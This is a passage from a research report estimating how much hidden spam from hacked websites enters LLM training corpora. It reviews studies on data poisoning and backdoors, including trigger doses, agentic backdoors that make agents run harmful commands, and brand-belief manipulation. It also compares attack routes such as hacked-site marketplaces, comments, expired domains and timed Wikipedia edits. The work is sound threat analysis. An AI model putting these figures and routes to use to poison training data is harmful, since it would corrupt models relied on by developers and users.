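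The 3.4% seems inconsistent with the paper's breakdown by platform, which lists 372,883 pages with comments in 100 of the crawl's files. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) gives 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files, or about 21,600 per file, so roughly 17% of pages would have comments. About 4% would have forms that accept comments without an account, and the 3.4% may be the share of pages with those forms. The discrepancy doesn't affect the estimate for hacked pages, which doesn't use the first factor.

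Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But to reach that amount, someone would have to try to post a comment on every page in the crawl. The comparison shows how much text could enter through comments, but it is little help in estimating how much anyone is likely to add.

The planted text made only a modest difference to filtering. With their original comments, 7.2% of pages passed, compared with 5.5% with the planted ones, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the gap significant. They also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Whether a comment gets through seems to depend mostly on the page around it. Based on the filters' rules, we would expect the same for a short hidden block in a long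 article.

The estimate has three acknowledged limits. AI companies' own crawlers may visit different pages than Common Crawl does, or visit pages more often. Some sites that appear to accept comments may block automated posting in ways that the HTML doesn't show. All the filtering results come from one pipeline.

### Why advertisements do not get through

Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on programmatic advertisements, which ad networks choose automatically when a visitor opens a page. Like comments, these ads put an outsider's words on someone else's site. In the stored HTML of 330,567 pages, they found more than a million ad slots. About 93% were empty placeholders for a script to fill, nearly all the rest were unidentifiable, 0.15% were image banners, and none contained a text ad.

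Reloading 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran their scripts hardly helped. The researchers found that 75.9% of the ad slots held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% held readable text, but none came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of that text was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray program code. The second factor in the formula is therefore practically zero, however many pages carry ads.

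This result excludes sponsored articles and ads that publishers place themselves. It also applies only partly to spam that attackers add with a script, because a crawler that renders pages could still pick up the links if the script writes them into the page outside any frame.

### What changes for a hacked page

If attackers have already altered a page, P(injectable) is 1. With the comment figures for the other two factors, the estimate becomes:

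1 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 4%

This assumes that the crawler's copy contains the spam. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into pages that Common Crawl had already stored, so they did not have to consider whether the server would send the text to CCBot or whether the owner would delete it before the crawler visited. An estimate for hacked pages needs a separate factor for each of these.

Comments are also an imperfect stand-in for hidden blocks because they are visible, while Resiliparse's main-content mode removes the invisible text it can recognize. The tool's manual, *HTML2Text*, also lists a setting that treats comment sections as main content, so the share of comments Resiliparse keeps can depend on a setting unrelated to hidden spam.

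The filtering figure has similar problems. The planted comments were fluent sentences that replaced similar text, whereas hidden spam is mostly keywords added to the page. A few keywords would probably make little difference, but the Indonesian university page with 715 repetitions of "slot" would be much more likely to fail the filter than a page with a planted comment. On the other hand, most of the comment pages ran on WordPress, and a quality classifier may score a typical blog lower than a university's page about water pollution. Overall, 4% is probably too high for blocks hidden with `display: none`, mainly because of extraction. For other kinds of hidden text, it could be too high or too low.

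### A low, middle and high case

The cases below start from a hacked page that Common Crawl visits once in a 30-day period. They add factors for cloaking, timing and duplicates, and adjust the extraction factor for hidden styling.

No source gives the share of hacked pages that hide their spam from crawlers like CCBot, so the cloaking values are assumptions. The high value of 1 would fit the Indonesian pages, since the researchers' crawler could read the spam on all of them.

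Timing is better documented. A page that carries spam for the median Indonesian repair time has a 4.5% chance of being infected at a random moment in the 30 days, and the average for all Indonesian pages, including the neglected ones, is about 28%. The high value comes from a different kind of hidden text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems, which were confirmed on 9,676 pages. Where the Internet Archive had a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% of the pages already contained such instructions, and a year earlier 65.8% did.

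The 93.1% is a high estimate for spam, because about 80% of the instructions in Common Crawl came from the sites' own operators, who had no reason to remove them. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in page elements were gone. The high value therefore suits only a hacked site that nobody maintains.

For hidden styling, the middle case assumes that Resiliparse removes every `display: none` block and treats everything else like a comment. Attackers used `display: none` on 51.7% of the Indonesian pages, which leaves 0.719 × 0.483 ≈ 0.35. In the low case, only text positioned off the screen survives, which gives 0.719 × 0.228 ≈ 0.16. The high case keeps the comment figure of 0.719. The high case would be more realistic if spammers hid text as the operators in Khodayari and colleagues' study did. Of the 2,703 instructions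 hidden by styling in that study, 2,397 had a text color or contrast that made them unreadable. An extraction tool that doesn't render the page often won't detect that such text is hidden.

The duplicate factor is based on Dolma 3, which Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, or 25% of the original number. Most of the loss came from exact copies, which made up 67% of the original documents. A hacked copy isn't identical to a clean copy of the same page, so exact matching would keep both. Near-duplicate matching removed 23% of the remaining documents, and it could discard a hacked copy and keep a later clean one. The low case uses the full loss, and the middle case uses only the near-duplicate loss. Graf and colleagues found that a duplicate filter made no difference to their comment pages, but a small sample contains few of the matching copies in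 a whole crawl.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server sends the spam to the crawler | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| The spam is online during the visit | 0.045 | 0.28 | 0.93 | Low and middle derived from Indonesian repair times; high borrowed from hidden AI instructions |
| Extraction keeps the spam | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.72 | Borrowed from comments; low and middle reduced using Indonesian hiding methods |
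| The page passes the filters | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 | Borrowed from comments |
| The copy survives deduplication | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1 | Low and middle borrowed from Dolma 3; high assumed |
| **Share of hacked pages whose spam is included** | **0.0025%** | **0.2%** | **3.7%** | Product of all five |
| **Share if the stored copy contains the spam** | **0.2%** | **1.5%** | **4.0%** | Product of the last three |

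The high case is about 1,500 times the low one. Timing alone accounts for a factor of about 20, so a better list of infection dates would narrow the range more than another test of the filters. The low case is less plausible than it looks, because it requires every factor to be unfavorable to the spam at once. It also covers only a single visit, while Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls.

The table keeps the filter factor fixed, which understates the uncertainty. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through rebuilt pipelines from extraction onwards. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's 15.3% and DCLM's 0.2%. Only 28.1% of the pages were in English, and all three pipelines select English text. If nearly all the surviving pages were in English, an English page had about a 31% chance of being kept by FineWeb's pipeline, 54% by C4's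 and 0.7% by DCLM's, though the DCLM figure rests on only about four surviving pages. The chance for a hacked page on an American university's site could therefore be well above 5.5% for one corpus and well below it for another.

Multiplying averages from different studies can also go wrong when the factors are related. Suppose half of all hacked pages sit on neglected sites, where the spam is always online but only 2% of pages pass the filters. The other half are on well-kept sites, where the spam is online 5% of the time and 10% of pages pass. The true share is:

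0.5 × 1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1.25%

The averages are 52.5% for timing and 6% for filtering. Multiplying them gives 3.15%, which is two and a half times the correct share. HalfLife avoids this error by measuring each stage on the pages that passed the one before. That isn't possible for the table, because nobody has measured all the stages on one set of hacked pages.

### How to measure the rate directly

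A direct measurement would start with a list of confirmed hacked pages and the dates when each one started and stopped carrying spam. The Indonesian researchers' hourly checks produced such records. The list should separate altered pages from pages that spammers created, because filters treat the two very differently.

The next step is to check whether Common Crawl copied each page while it was infected. Common Crawl's *URL Index* allows bulk searches, so it is the right tool for a long list. For single pages, Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* explains how to download just one record using its file name, position and length. Many short infections will have no matching copy. For example, the August 2026 crawl ran only from the 7th to the 20th of the month, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), so it could not have captured spam that appeared on the 21st.

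An index entry doesn't prove that the stored copy contains the spam, so someone then has to check the copy itself. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this for text from crawler traps and a data-poisoning service. They started with eight addresses that were supposed to serve such text and found it in Common Crawl for only three. Of the others, one blocked AI crawlers, one added its text with a script, and one had returned only "too many requests" errors. The three addresses had 704 captures but only 564 different documents, because one site reused the same pages under many addresses. Anyone counting hacked pages should likewise report whether they are counting captures or distinct texts.

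This check would also provide the missing figure for cloaking. If a page carried spam on the day of the crawl but the stored copy is clean, the likely explanations are cloaking, a script, or a short gap in the infection. The stored HTML would usually show whether the page had a suspicious script. But the list would have to include pages that researchers found by posing as Googlebot, or it would leave out most of the cloaked ones.

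Researchers can run the copies that do contain spam through open extraction and filtering code, then count how many pages survive and how many still contain the spam. Deduplication is harder to reproduce because most of the matching pages are elsewhere in the crawl, but a search of the released corpus can cover that stage. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used both methods for Nepenthes. Their rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived pages. At that rate, about one of the 34 captures in the crawl that supplied their single FineWeb match would survive. This agreement is encouraging, but one page is a weak test.

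The survival rate also needs a comparison. If 2% of hacked pages survive, the filters might be catching the spam, or they might be discarding 98% of all pages from those sites. A comparison with clean pages from the same sites and crawl, matched by language and length, would settle this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses Common Crawl's index to sample pages with known probabilities, and the same method would keep the choice of clean pages from being arbitrary. Matching by length matters because, according to the same paper, only 58% of Common Crawl's captures yield at least 500 characters of text, so a random clean page may be nearly empty.

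### How many pages a study would need

The usual formula for the sample size, from the statistician William Cochran, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. A margin of five percentage points, which is common in surveys, would be useless for a rate of 1%, so for low rates it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the rate. The numbers below are counts of hacked pages whose stored copy contains the spam.

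| Aim | If the rate is 1% | If the rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of at least one survivor | 299 | 74 |
| An estimate within half of the true rate | 1,522 | 369 |
| An estimate within a quarter of the true rate | 6,086 | 1,476 |
| An 80% chance of detecting that clean pages survive twice as often | about 2,300, plus as many clean pages | about 550, plus as many clean pages |

These figures assume the pages are independent. Pages on one site share a template and often the same spam, so they tend to pass or fail together. As a result, 100 pages from one university provide much less information than one page from each of 100 universities. The simplest solution is to take one page per site.

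The original list has to be several times larger than the sample. With the middle values for cloaking and timing, 14% of visited pages would have spam in the stored copy, so getting 1,522 usable copies would require about 10,900 hacked pages that Common Crawl had visited. The 346 Indonesian pages would yield about 96 copies even if Common Crawl had visited all of them during the month. If none of those 96 survived the filters, the true survival rate could be as high as 3%.

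## How much planted text it takes to change a model

About 250 documents are enough to plant the simplest kind of backdoor, even in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. More complicated behaviours have needed much more text. Belief manipulation starts to show with a similar amount of text, but most of the effect disappears when developers train the model further to turn it into a chatbot.

### The 250-document result

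For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

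The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 tokens. They considered the backdoor successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size when the training data included 250 planted documents, but the backdoor failed with 100.

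The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect had depended on that percentage, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents. A bigger corpus therefore doesn't dilute this kind of poison much, and it gives an attacker more pages to plant text on.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

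Both behaviours are very simple, since the model only has to learn that one string predicts a change in the text that follows. The researchers could test for this straight after pretraining, the initial training on web text, but they did not check whether either backdoor survives the later stages that produce a chatbot. The figure of 250 also refers to documents in the finished corpus. At the middle inclusion rate of 0.2% estimated earlier, someone would have to alter about 125,000 pages to get that many included.

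### What survives later training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison survives this post-training. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. They tried four behaviours:

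- Writing gibberish after a trigger survived, in some models on every test prompt.
- Repeating the user's confidential instructions after a trigger survived, and larger models were more vulnerable.
- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably survive.
- Favouring a product or a false fact, with no trigger, survived.

In the third case the trigger still changed the output, often into incoherent text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained for only about 5% of a full run, may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that safety training always removes such a backdoor.

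The researchers also tested smaller amounts of planted text for the gibberish attack. Its effect clearly persisted at 0.001% of the training data (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the 2025 study, 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) were too few and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough, so its threshold falls within the same range.

A harder behaviour needs more planted text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts.

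| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Result after all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0% to 1.4% in four runs |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% in three runs |
| 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% or 92.7% in the largest model, depending on the trigger |

The 92.7% rate is for a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, and the 10.5% rate is for a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into the agent's input. For a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

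The first row is consistent with the 250-document result, because its documents were much shorter and contained about an eighth as much text in total. The fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than the 250 in the earlier experiment but had almost no effect. The exact threshold is uncertain. The 20.8% came from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. Three models of that size averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many documents and the same kind of trigger, though they also had more clean data.

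### Poison that is hard to recognize

Indirect poisoning teaches a model to produce text that never appears in its training data, so searching the corpus for the feared behaviour, such as praise for a particular brand, would miss the poison. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Winter Soldier* with models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained on it. They used an existing model to find texts that would push a new model towards a secret response to a secret prompt. A statistical test could detect the response even when the poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

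This method is poorly suited to hidden blocks on hacked pages. The attacker needs to know how the target model splits text into tokens and must first train a similar model. The resulting texts are incoherent, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists after post-training.

Another way to check suspicious text is to train a small model on it and see how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can miss a backdoor, because some poisoned data works only when the model also trains on clean data. The researchers told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained further on these lists alone, never answered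 in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in reply to requests with other names or none, the copy responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Their explanation is that the model can't tell at first whether the number task or the name goes with German. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for how strongly the trigger brings out the behaviour, from 0 to 1:

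L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how readily the model links the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. With 100 poisoned examples, L stays at about 0.06 however much matching clean data there is. In the experiment, too, the backdoor appeared only once there were about 500 poisoned examples.

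A web corpus contains many clean pages that resemble any hacked one, including other pages from the same site, so the effect could in principle occur there. This is still conjecture, because all the language-model experiments fine-tuned two small existing models and none involved pretraining.

### Belief manipulation

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. Graf and colleagues tested it by pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, plus short texts that favoured one brand over another. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first brand, for reasons such as safety or comfort. They planted 40 of these in the training data and kept 20 for testing.

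The test gives a model two versions of the same answer with the brand names swapped and measures how often it assigns the higher probability to the version that favours the planted brand. An unbiased model should score about 50%. At 1.3 billion parameters, a clean model scored 52.5% and a model trained on data with 0.1% poison scored 71.5%, a shift of 19.0 points. After instruction tuning (training on example conversations), the shift fell to 2.6 points.

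The researchers set the dose as a percentage, but the results make more sense as a count. Each model had about 40 training tokens per parameter, which gives these totals for three of the five sizes:

| Planted tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
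| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the shift grows with the number of planted tokens, almost regardless of model size, then levels off at about 19 points. The smallest model shifted by 18.6 points with 2.6 million planted tokens. The largest shifted by 18.7 points with 5.2 million, although it had 20 times as much training data. The 2025 study found the same pattern for backdoors, though larger models may simply learn more from each example.

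At the lowest rate, planted text made up 0.001% of the largest model's roughly 52 billion training tokens, or about 520,000 tokens. The insertions that Graf and colleagues used to measure inclusion averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 insertions. At an inclusion rate of 0.2%, an attacker would have to alter about 5 million pages to get that many included.

Instruction tuning removes more of the effect in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. With 20 test questions per brand pair, the remaining 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

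The format of the planted text also matters. The figures above are for texts formatted as conversations, with user and assistant labels. Without labels, the poison shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 after it, so no effect remained. A paragraph hidden on a web page would look more like the unlabelled text.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues found more lasting effects in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. Their poison also consisted of labelled conversations. Both studies compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so neither shows how often a chatbot would recommend the planted brand in its own words.

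Models may also adopt false facts suddenly. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that continued pretraining on false statements kept their original preference for a while and then switched abruptly. Under full poisoning, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. With the same exposure, models adopted some false statements much more easily than others, so the average amount of text needed may be a poor predictor of the amount needed for a particular claim.

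### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this. They put four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rewriting |
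|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger in a harmful question and answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes most backdoors because they depend on an exact trigger string. In the third row, the harmful answer survived on 70.0% of the pages, but without its trigger it could no longer form the intended backdoor. Brand claims keep their meaning when reworded, so about two-thirds survived.

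However, the surviving claims may have less influence than the originals. Only 34.3% of the pages kept the claim in question-and-answer form, and the planted text without labels had no lasting effect on the largest model. Nobody has yet trained a model on the rewritten pages to test this.

### What ordinary spam does to a model

Injected spam repeats brand names and search terms on a scale that few poisoners could match. No published experiment appears to have compared models trained with and without real injected spam, so the evidence comes from related kinds of junk text.

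The clearest measured effect is that models include scam addresses in the code they write. In November 2024, a user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code from ChatGPT that sent his private key to a scam website. The scammers had posted instructions for their fake service on platforms such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. To test whether this was an isolated case, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025, *Scam2Prompt*) collected 28,570 known scam pages that were still online and had language models turn them into ordinary programming requests. When they gave the requests to four widely used models, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address.

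The researchers then took 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had already produced malicious code. The 4.24% rate doesn't describe everyday programming either, since every request started from a scam page.

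The models wrote this code without searching the web, so the likely source is their training data, which Chen and colleagues could not inspect. Hidden spam links are probably less effective than the scammers' instructions at teaching a model web addresses, because the instructions displayed the address as part of the text, while a spam link usually puts it only in the HTML markup, which text extraction discards.

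Spam could also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether random junk had replaced part of the pretraining text. They compared the perplexity of each pair on clean text, where lower is better, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

D ≈ C × r^k

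Here D is the relative increase in perplexity, r is the share of junk, and C and k depend on the model and on how long it has trained. A tenth as much junk would do a tenth of the damage if k were 1, and a hundredth of the damage if k were 2. Both C and k rose with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger k means that the damage shrinks faster as junk becomes rarer, so bigger models are not necessarily more sensitive to very small amounts.

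Halder and colleagues used larger shares of junk than the poisoning studies did. Their results are more relevant to the Slovak part of FineWeb2, where one content farm supplied 12.3% of the words, than to a few hidden casino keywords per thousand pages. Any loss of general quality from so few keywords is probably too small to measure.

It is unknown whether spam makes a model favour the brands it advertises. Large campaigns easily exceed 10,000 insertions, the number that shifted brand preferences before tuning in one experiment. But the texts planted in that experiment gave reasons why one brand was better, while spam keywords such as "garden chairs cheap" make no comparison. A model trained on these keywords may learn mainly that they occur together. The AI-written articles that spammers placed on Nvidia's and other trusted domains consist of full sentences, so they could teach a model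 claims as well as names.

The spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary probably appeared only rarely in its training data, so its strange responses to them don't show that spam changed its opinions.

### Why the largest models may respond differently

The biggest uncertainty is whether the number of planted documents or their percentage of the training data matters in much larger corpora. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' 250-document study was trained on. If the number matters, 10,000 short insertions might still be enough to shift a brand preference before tuning. If the percentage matters, a dose of 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, or about 3 million insertions. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number needed stayed about the same while the amount of clean data grew more than 20-fold. That is good evidence that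 the number matters, but applying it to a corpus the size of FineWeb is still a long extrapolation.

Developers also often train models on far more than 20 or 40 tokens per parameter. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, so the effects of poison that appears early in a long run might fade. But poison spread across many crawls would keep appearing throughout training.

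Model size has had opposite effects on how well different kinds of poison survive post-training. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived better as models grew, with the more effective trigger reaching success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% in successively larger models. The brand preferences faded more in larger models. One possible reason is that clean conversations rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct it, but they do affect how a model answers ordinary questions. No experiment has tested both kinds of poison in the same models.

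The companies with the largest models don't publish their full data pipelines. They may filter or rewrite text more aggressively than the open projects do, which would leave less planted text in the training data. Many developers end pretraining with a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poisoned text affects a model at that stage. A block of hidden spam on a well-written university page could get the same extra weight as the rest of the page.

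## Whether poisoners have reason to use hacked sites, and whether any have

Someone who wants to plant text on a trusted domain can buy access to a hacked one for a few dollars, but other routes into training data are legal or less risky. No public report appears to confirm that anyone has planted text on a hacked site to influence a model's training. However, scammers and advertisers have used trusted sites, some apparently hacked, to steer chatbots that search the web while they answer.

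### Access to hacked sites is already for sale

Sebborn's *How Fraudsters Are Poisoning Search Results to Promote Phishing Sites* describes Hacklink, a marketplace that the security company Netcraft investigated in 2025. Buyers choose from thousands of hacked sites and enter the links and keywords they want, and the platform inserts them into those sites. Prices often start at $1 per listing, though domains with a strong reputation, such as those ending in .gov, may cost more. Neon SEO Academy, a group that promotes gambling sites in Turkey, claims access to more than 15,000 hacked sites. Sebborn thinks the true number is probably much higher, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

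SC Media's *Massive HaxorSEO backlink marketplace examined* describes a second marketplace, which offers more than a thousand links on hacked domains, mostly for $6 each. Most of the domains are 15 to 20 years old. The listings include scores for a domain's authority and its risk of being flagged as spam.

A poisoner would want much the same kind of domain as a spammer, since Common Crawl favours reputable domains and blocklists seldom include them. The site's owner may also not notice the hack. In 2025, CERT.br, Brazil's national computer security team, presented the case of a hacked Brazilian education site whose spam existed only in the server's memory and left no permanent change in the site's files. But the malware cloaked this spam, so training crawlers probably received the clean page.

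Groups that already control thousands of hacked sites have the most reason to try poisoning, because they have done the work of breaking in and taken the legal risk. They could add a paragraph about a client's casino alongside the links they already insert.

The marketplaces' standard product is poorly suited to poisoning, though. A listing is a link with a few keywords, whereas the documents in the 250-document backdoor experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens each. Hacklink also inserts links with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run. And if all 15,000 of the claimed sites carried planted text on one page each, only about 30 of those pages would end up in a corpus at the middle inclusion rate of 0.2%. Planting text on every page of the same sites would get many more pages into the corpus, but the text would also be easier to notice.

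### Why another route may suit a poisoner better

Breaking into a website is a crime in most countries. A poisoner who buys access instead depends on a seller who may be caught or may sell the same page to other customers. Planted text that praises a brand also casts suspicion on whoever benefits, and Common Crawl's copy preserves the evidence after the owner has cleaned the page.

A site's owner could also easily remove planted text before Common Crawl's next visit, if there is one. Half of the repaired Indonesian pages were clean within 33 hours.

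A trusted domain also helps a poisoner less in training than in search, because the main open corpora's quality filters do not use a page's address. Once a crawler has copied a fluent article from an ordinary website, the article can pass those filters as easily as one from a hacked site.

| Route | Cost | Control over the text | Risk of discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own website | Low, but a new site needs links before crawlers copy much of it | Full, for as long as the site stays online | Legal in itself; a corpus builder can block the whole domain |
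| Public comments | Low per comment, but it takes many | Limited to short texts that moderators can delete | Repeated wording and automated posting stand out |
| Expired domain | A registration fee, often small | Full, and old links still point to the domain | Registration records can show a new owner |
| Timed Wikipedia edit | Free | Often lasts only minutes or hours | Wikipedia logs every edit, and editors can ban the account |
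| Hacked site | From about $1 for a link; custom text may cost more | Lasts until the owner or another intruder changes the page | A crime; the owner, the hosting company or the police may investigate |

Of the methods that appear legal, posting comments is the closest substitute for hacking pages. At the inclusion rates estimated earlier, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempted comments on random pages, compared with 125,000 hacked pages. A poster who chose only pages that accept comments would need far fewer attempts.

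Graf and colleagues tested automated posting on their own copy of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample. With the default settings, all three of their posting methods worked without an account, though spam protection on real sites would make this harder.

### Expired domains and timed edits to Wikipedia

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined two routes that make inclusion in training data much more predictable. They did not study hacking, which they noted could only make an attacker more successful.

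The first route exploits image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so users have to download the images from those addresses themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, a stranger can buy it and supply different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterward. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builder and its later users see different content.

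Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. Collecting the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some domains expired during that time. On the day the dataset came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images.

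To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten they studied. They logged the requests to those domains and answered them only with error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated the attack on a local copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model. The model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter flagged a harmless picture as indecent about 90% of the time.

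This attack doesn't carry over directly to text corpora such as FineWeb, which distribute the text itself. Someone who buys an expired domain can't alter the copies that Common Crawl has already stored. They can only publish new pages on the domain and hope that a future crawl collects them.

The second route is to edit a Wikipedia article just before software copies it into one of the site's regular snapshots, which many training datasets use. The researchers call this frontrunning. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the software copied it. At the time of the study, the software worked through the English articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article.

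An edit fails if it is made after the copy, or so early that an editor removes it before the copy. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot if they were timed to best balance these two risks. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would probably stop anyone from reaching such percentages across the whole encyclopedia.

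After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints of the original images. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to reject any image whose hash has changed. But this also rejects many harmless images, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had none.

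Carlini and colleagues recommended copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

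The team also looked for earlier attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single match, a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every image request. They found none in LAION-400M.

### State-linked text from its operators' own websites

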